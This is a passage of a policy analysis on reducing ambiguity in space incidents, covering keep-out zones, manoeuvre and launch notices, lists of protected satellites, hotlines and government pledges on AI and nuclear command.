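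Klein and Starling Daniels (2026), in *Countering Russian escalation in space*, a report for the Atlantic Council, also favour making attacks futile, which they judge more important for influencing Russian leaders than threatening retaliation. But they add that a Russian nuclear weapon in orbit could change the rationale for large low-orbit constellations. An Aviation Week opinion article, *Golden Dome Revives Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapons Concerns*, compares the danger with what happened to Telstar 1, a communications satellite damaged by radiation after an American nuclear test in space in 1962. One explosion can damage many satellites, and the Space Force has so far prioritised tracking over radiation hardening in its new satellites. Lerch also mentions Chinese research on a powerful ground-based microwave weapon, which might be able to attack one satellite after another without using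 a missile for each.

Missile defence gives Russia and China a stronger motive to develop such weapons. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would rely on tracking satellites to guide its interceptors. Russian leaders may fear that it could stop the missiles they would use to retaliate after an American first strike. Stein writes that the Soviet Union and Russia invested in anti-satellite weapons to keep their nuclear deterrent credible. If Moscow saw the tracking satellites as a threat to that deterrent, it would want to be able to disable all of them, even if they also gave the United States more reliable warning.

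The constellation would therefore probably reduce the danger from a dead battery, a piece of debris or an attack on one satellite. It could increase the danger of a deliberate attack on all of them, especially if the United States gave up its hardened geostationary satellites before the new ones could survive a nuclear explosion. The planned satellites in medium orbit might provide some backup. Using separate satellites for missile defence would weaken the motive to attack the warning system, but the Pentagon intends its new satellites to do both jobs.

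## Agreements that make incidents easier to judge

Operators can measure a satellite's path but can rarely determine its purpose. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how their satellites will behave near one another, so that a departure from the agreed behaviour would be evidence about the satellite's purpose. Diplomats call such agreements confidence-building measures. Supporters recommend them for many reasons, including slowing arms races and reducing debris. They help someone judge an incident if they make an ambiguous event clearer before anyone has to act on it.

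States currently have few agreed norms of behaviour against which to judge an incident. Raju (2026) points out in *Space security governance* that international law does not explicitly oblige a state to announce a proximity operation or to keep its spacecraft a certain distance from another state's. In *Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs*, Weeden considers four responses to uninvited approaches in geostationary orbit: better surveillance data, norms of behaviour, keep-out zones and guardian satellites. A state can launch guardian satellites by itself, but norms and keep-out zones need its rivals' cooperation.

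### Keep-out zones

A keep-out zone is an agreed volume around a satellite that another state's spacecraft should not enter without consent. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021), in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, give the most detailed proposal. China, Russia and the United States would each promise not to manoeuvre a satellite within 700 kilometres of another's declared satellites in geostationary orbit or in Molniya orbit, a type of highly elliptical orbit. The main conditions are:

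- Each state gives the others a confidential list of its protected satellites every year, and can change it at any time.
- A satellite on its way to a new position may pass through a zone if its owner gives at least 24 hours' notice, keeps it at least 250 kilometres from the protected satellite and sends no others at the same time.
- If two satellites in different Molniya orbits are going to pass within 700 kilometres of each other, neither has to move, but both owners give 24 hours' notice.

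A larger radius gives more warning time but forces more satellites to move. In January 2021, zones of one degree, or slightly over 700 kilometres, would have required seven geostationary satellites to move, and zones of two degrees 15. An intruder saving fuel would take about a day to get from the edge of a 700-kilometre zone to the centre. It would need only two burns of about 2.7 metres per second each, one to start drifting and one to stop.

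A faster intruder leaves less time to respond. The table shows how long an intruder takes to travel from the edge of the zone to its centre at a constant closing speed, for the proposed radius, a smaller zone of 500 kilometres and the 250-kilometre minimum.

| Closing speed | 250 km | 500 km | 700 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.9 hours | 13.9 hours | 19.4 hours |
| 30 m/s | 2.3 hours | 4.6 hours | 6.5 hours |
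| 100 m/s | 42 minutes | 83 minutes | 117 minutes |

A faster approach uses more fuel. Acton and colleagues equate a year's routine fuel use with a six-hour crossing in one passage and with a crossing of two to three hours in another. By the standard equations for relative motion in orbit, crossing 700 kilometres in six hours and stopping takes a total velocity change of about 70 metres per second, and doing it in two hours takes about 200. A large satellite begins its life with enough fuel for 1,000 to 4,000 metres per second, which is enough for even the two-hour crossing. An attacker that meant to collide would need only half the velocity change because it would not have to stop.

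The warning also starts only when somebody notices the intruder. If a state observes the area every two hours, an intruder that enters a 500-kilometre zone at a random moment and approaches the centre at 100 metres per second has about a 31 percent chance of reaching it unseen. With a 700-kilometre zone, the chance falls to about 3 percent, although an intruder that knew the observation schedule could improve its chances.

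Zones cannot stop an attack, but in Defense One's *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (2021), Acton and MacDonald argue that zones would still be useful. They reason that an attacker would have to cross a zone first, which would give the owner time to move its satellite, and that a state at war that did not intend to attack these satellites would have a selfish reason to stay out. They also think negotiating zones during a war would be next to impossible, so governments should start in peacetime.

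The larger benefit is that an unannounced approach becomes stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign military satellites come within 700 kilometres of a warning satellite in 20 percent of ordinary weeks, and that an attacking spacecraft would certainly do so. An approach then multiplies the odds of an attack by five. If all three states announced their harmless visits, unannounced ones might fall to 1 percent of ordinary weeks, and each would multiply the odds by 100. Leaders who had put the chance of an attack at 10 percent would raise it to 36 percent after an approach without the agreement, and to 92 percent after an unannounced approach with it.

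The agreement would remove many false suspicions, but an innocent breach would look far worse than it does now. DSP-23, an American warning satellite, failed in 2008 and drifted east along the geostationary ring. A dead satellite drifting into a zone would not break the proposed rule, which forbids only manoeuvring into one. But its owner would have to admit the failure quickly, or others might mistake the drift for a deliberate approach.

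The zones would not have covered the Russian approaches that have caused the most argument. The approaches to USA 245 and ICEYE-X36 happened in low orbit, where the zones would not apply. Russia's Luch spacecraft have approached commercial satellites in the geostationary ring, but the proposal protects only satellites that the three governments own.

But it would restrict the American surveillance satellites that patrol just above and below the ring. A satellite that drifts past the ring at one degree a day is about 78 kilometres above or below it, so it would enter one zone after another and come well inside the 250-kilometre minimum. The United States would have to fly these satellites further away, where they would see less, or negotiate an exception that Russia and China would want too.

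Acton and colleagues expect the main political obstacle to be that China and Russia want to be able to threaten American satellites in high orbits. But they argue that both countries have more to protect there as they deploy more of their own warning and communications satellites. That argument has become stronger since 2021, because the Pentagon now plans to move missile warning out of geostationary orbit. In low orbit, such zones would be useless because two satellites on crossing paths can approach each other at 10 kilometres a second, closing a 700-kilometre gap in 70 seconds. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Securing our military satellites against shadowing spacecraft*, the analyst Brian Chow argues for keeping zones for at least ten years to protect older satellites such as SBIRS. Russia and China might need them for longer.

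There is also a legal objection, because the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming any part of space. The proposal avoids this objection by binding only the three states that accept it.

### Notice of manoeuvres and launches

A state could also explain an unusual manoeuvre before others have to guess its purpose. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (Reitmann, 2026) offers diplomats draft wording under which states would publish the timing and trajectories of proximity operations in military tests and exercises, and announce when one satellite will release another. Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) recommends notice of launches, manoeuvres and close approaches where possible. It suggests sending the notices through the United Nations under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, which already covers information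 about space activities. Governments would then receive them without having to search one another's websites.

Such notices would have helped in September 2026, when two American warning satellites manoeuvred during an exercise that Space Command described publicly only after it ended. When Cosmos 2542 released Cosmos 2543 in 2019, a notice from Russia could have explained where the second satellite came from, though not what Russia meant to do with it. Trackers could check compliance by comparing announced burns with observed ones.

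A state could still announce a hostile approach as an inspection. The notice would help expose the lie only when the spacecraft left its announced path, which might be minutes before an attack. This is a good reason to combine notice with a minimum distance, as the keep-out proposal does.

Commanders object that advance notice of manoeuvres would make their satellites more predictable and so easier to hit. A narrower rule could require notice only of manoeuvres towards another state's satellites, which would still let satellites dodge in other directions without warning.

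Russia and the United States notify each other of certain ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. China and Russia made their own notification agreement in 2009 and extended it for ten years in 2020. When Acton and colleagues compared these arrangements in 2021, China and the United States had no such agreement with each other. No state had promised to announce tests of gliders or missile defences, or launches of rockets that fall back to Earth without reaching orbit, such as the Norwegian rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. Acton and colleagues proposed requiring 24 hours' notice of all space launches and of most missile tests with flights of more than 500 kilometres.

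Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crew. A standard format for launch notices that warning software could read would make such failures less likely, and officers would only have to check whether an announced rocket kept to its stated direction.

### What automated monitoring adds to verification

Programs are much better at checking rules about distance and notice than at judging intentions. A program that looks for hostile approaches has very few real examples to learn from, whereas checking a keep-out zone requires only the positions of two satellites, an agreed radius and a list of notices. Position errors of a few kilometres hardly matter at the edge of a 700-kilometre zone. A hostile operator would have to keep its satellite waiting at least 700 kilometres away or commit a breach that others could detect.

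Acton and colleagues propose that participants verify the agreement with their own sensors, ideally by observing the satellites near their own every two or three hours. They count about 100 Chinese, Russian and American satellites in geostationary orbit. Observing each one every two hours would produce about 1,200 observations a day. Software could compare these with the zones and the notices, predict which satellites would enter a zone, and direct telescopes to search for any satellite that had left its expected position.

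Software cannot fill gaps in what the sensors observe. The Canadian surveillance satellite NEOSSat cannot observe within 45 degrees of the Sun, so it loses sight of any given geostationary satellite for about six hours a day. An intruder approaching at 30 metres per second could travel about 650 kilometres in that time. In 2021 the three American radars known to track such high orbits appeared to leave a gap roughly between the longitudes of India and Vietnam, where about 30 of the 100 satellites were. Other sensors can cover these gaps, but a state with few sensors could not be sure its rivals were complying.

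Acton and colleagues judged that the United States could probably already verify the zones, that Russia's surveillance was less capable, and that China's was probably weaker still. China has since caught up somewhat, and the Space Force now credits it with at least ten satellites that observe other spacecraft. Russia may therefore have the most trouble verifying the agreement, but it may also gain the most from it because it has so few warning satellites.

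States would still need to treat a program's report of a breach with caution, because two states with different sensors might disagree about whether a satellite had crossed the line or even about who owned it. If a satellite carried software that could defend it, its designers should not treat a breach as permission to attack.

### A list of satellites not to be touched

*NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability* (Cleobury and Mennesson, 2025) proposes that China, Russia and the United States promise not to target one another's nuclear command satellites, including those that give early warning. One state could go first, as the United States did in 2022 when it renounced destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force Secretary, put the idea more bluntly at an NTI event in November 2026: "Don't touch these because you might start a nuclear war."

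A list would help states judge what an attack on a satellite meant, though not find out why a satellite had failed. At present, a state could disable a Chinese TJS satellite without knowing whether it provided missile warning. If China had listed the satellite, the attacker could not claim ignorance, and both sides would know in advance how seriously China would take the loss. An attack on a listed satellite would therefore be stronger evidence of nuclear intentions than the same attack is today. As with the zones, a list is useful only if states mostly keep the promise.

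A list of the most important satellites could tell an enemy what to hit. This matters less for the United States, which publicly describes SBIRS as a crucial part of its nuclear command, than for China, which does not identify its warning satellites. Governments could exchange the list in confidence, but a rival's military planners would be its most interested readers. A better answer is to include other satellites in the list. The keep-out proposal lets a state declare any satellite it owns in the relevant orbits, so a declaration would not reveal which ones serve nuclear forces.

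But a list that hides the nuclear satellites among others makes it easier to shelter conventional ones. A state could declare every communications satellite its army uses and accuse anyone who jammed one of risking nuclear war. Governments could limit how many satellites each side lists. Ten each would cover the American warning satellites now in high orbits and the full constellation that Russia plans, but not the satellites that carry nuclear orders. A limit would only partly solve the problem, because SBIRS also helps defend air bases against conventional missiles, and Russia would give up a real advantage in a conventional war by leaving it alone. Russia would be even less likely to exempt 154 low-orbit satellites that are also meant to guide American interceptors.

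Cleobury and Mennesson expect China to see the promise as favouring the United States, which has the most satellites of this kind, and suggest making it part of a larger package. They also concede that the three states would struggle to define a nuclear command satellite or an attack on one, and that each would have to judge compliance using its own surveillance. But they say a political declaration is only a starting point. That is reasonable for diplomacy, but a vague promise would be little use to an officer who had to decide whether ten minutes of jamming had broken it.

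### Limits on tests, lasers and cyber operations

By 2021 no state had destroyed a satellite in a high orbit as a test, so states would give up little by banning such tests. A ban could also make later satellite failures slightly easier to interpret, because an untested weapon is less likely to work and so less likely to be used. Cleobury and Mennesson include limits on counterspace tests in their proposed package. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, since a destructive test would leave fragments that several countries could track.

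A weapon in high orbit does not need to destroy anything. When China's Shijian-21 removed a piece of Chinese debris, it practised everything a hostile spacecraft would need to do to seize a satellite. Reitmann's draft would require the target's owner to agree before any docking or capture, but a state could still practise on its own satellites. Requiring states to give public notice of every capture, including captures of their own satellites, would at least keep other governments from being surprised.

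Lasers need a separate rule because dazzling a satellite leaves no fragments. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Prohibiting Interference* proposes buffer zones and low limits on how strongly a state may illuminate another's satellite. The owner could measure a breach of these limits with the satellite's own sensor. In 1975, such a limit would not have helped American officials determine whether they were seeing a laser or a burning pipeline, but a duty to announce large fires and laser tests might have let them find out weeks sooner.

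Reitmann also proposes that states refrain from cyber operations against the ground systems that control satellites or track objects in orbit, and from harmful interference with warning and nuclear command satellites. States would then make fewer frightening discoveries of foreign code in their warning systems, but the agreement would do almost nothing to help them interpret the ones they did make. Telescopes cannot detect a cyber breach, and investigators took weeks to trace the attack on the KA-SAT network. Spies would also be reluctant to give up access to a rival's nuclear systems, and the rival could not verify that they had done so.

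Restraint is worth having even if nobody can verify it, because a government that requires its leader's approval for any intrusion into nuclear command systems will probably carry out fewer of them. Cleobury and Mennesson point out that diplomats have made more progress on cyber security than on nuclear weapons or space, so cyber talks may be the easiest place to raise the subject.

### Shared data and crisis hotlines

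Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers in Colorado briefly monitored shared missile-warning data together, in case the date change disrupted either side's computers. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to create a permanent version in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center, where officers from both countries would have compared launch data and asked each other about anything unusual. Disputes over taxes and legal liability helped delay the centre, relations worsened, and it never opened. A memorandum from the same year on improving launch notices also never took effect.

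Such a centre could have made the 1995 alarm clearer within minutes. An American officer could have told a Russian officer that the United States had detected a single launch from Norway and had launched nothing itself. The Russian officer would have had reason to doubt this, since an attacker would say the same. But officers who had worked together for years and often checked each other's data against their own would have had some basis for judging the claim.

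A modern centre could cover satellites too. If a warning satellite failed, each side could send the other a standard file containing the positions of its own spacecraft near the satellite over the previous two days and the predicted paths of any fragments. Software could prepare the file in minutes, and the recipient could check it by telescope. The main objection is that the file would reveal how well the sender's sensors work and could help to aim a weapon. Limiting the exchange to the area around the failed satellite would reduce both risks, and the sender would reveal little about its own spacecraft that the other side could not eventually observe.

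Hotlines are easier to arrange. Moscow and Washington set one up within a year of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. A call can clear up an incident faster than any other measure discussed here, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Reitmann proposes lower-level contacts, with all satellite operators, including military ones, publishing contact details through a United Nations hub and replying promptly to one another. If two satellites' escape programs each misclassified the other satellite's move as pursuit, a call between the control rooms could clear up the confusion before either government heard of it. Operators could lie, but a statement such as "we will fire the engine at 14:00 and move away" is easy to check.

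### What governments have already agreed

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union fits the case of a failed warning satellite well. Each country promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no end date, but it requires only a message, with no supporting evidence, and China is not a party to it.

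The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nuclear weapons in orbit. According to NTI, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban in 2024, after the United States accused it of developing such a weapon. The treaty also requires states to consult before activities that might harmfully interfere with those of other states, but it does not mention proximity operations or warning satellites.

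In 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from the ground. The resolution is not binding, and China and Russia voted against it. It would not have applied to any of the satellite failures or close approaches that have puzzled analysts, because none of them involved such a missile.

Current negotiations take place in a United Nations working group open to all members. According to Project Ploughshares' *A Short Guide to the OEWG on PAROS in All Its Aspects*, the group combines two earlier efforts, one on responsible behaviour and one on further measures against an arms race. Raju reports that its first session, in April 2025, did not get past procedural matters and delegates agreed on an agenda only in July. Later that year, the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against the General Assembly's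 annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026) reports that delegations left Geneva after their second year of talks having achieved very little.

A narrower approach might work better. *Unlocking Progress on PAROS* (2025), from the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP, describes a workshop on proximity operations alone. Participants designed sequences of steps that began with something easy, such as a declaration of principles, and became more demanding. China, Russia and the United States could start such a sequence without waiting for other UN members.

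### Pledges on AI

Governments have also begun to make promises about AI and nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2025, Mexico put forward a General Assembly resolution that took the same position. Cleobury and Mennesson observe that neither the leaders' statement nor the resolution covers the satellites and networks that the decision depends on.

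*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the United States had announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. In November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) noted that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

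| Pledge | Does it cover the decision to launch? | Does it reach surveillance and warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Yes, for nuclear weapons | No |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Yes, for nuclear weapons | Not the satellites themselves |
| US–China channel for AI incidents, 2026 | No | Possibly, if both sides count a faulty warning program as an AI incident |
| Trump–Xi agreement, 2026, as Bessent described it | Yes | Only where a program makes a military decision, such as jamming another satellite |

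A president could keep the Biden–Xi promise and still order a nuclear strike because a classifier had wrongly blamed a satellite failure on an attack. The incident channel comes closest to addressing this risk. If an American program started issuing false alarms about Chinese spacecraft, officials could use the channel to tell Beijing that any odd American behaviour had a technical cause. Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, is not part of the channel or of either presidential agreement.

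Separate United Nations talks on autonomous weapons are unlikely to fill the gap soon. NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed in November to continue the talks for two more years without committing to binding rules. The talks concern lethal weapons, so they may not cover a satellite that disables another without killing anyone.

A pledge that covered warning systems would have to address evidence as well as launch authority. For example, each government could promise not to raise its nuclear alert because of a satellite failure until an officer had checked sensor data that had not passed through the automated assessment. Neither side could use telescopes to confirm that the other was keeping this promise. But officers from both sides could explain their procedures to one another and work through a hypothetical satellite failure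 together, as they might have done routinely if the centre in Moscow had opened.
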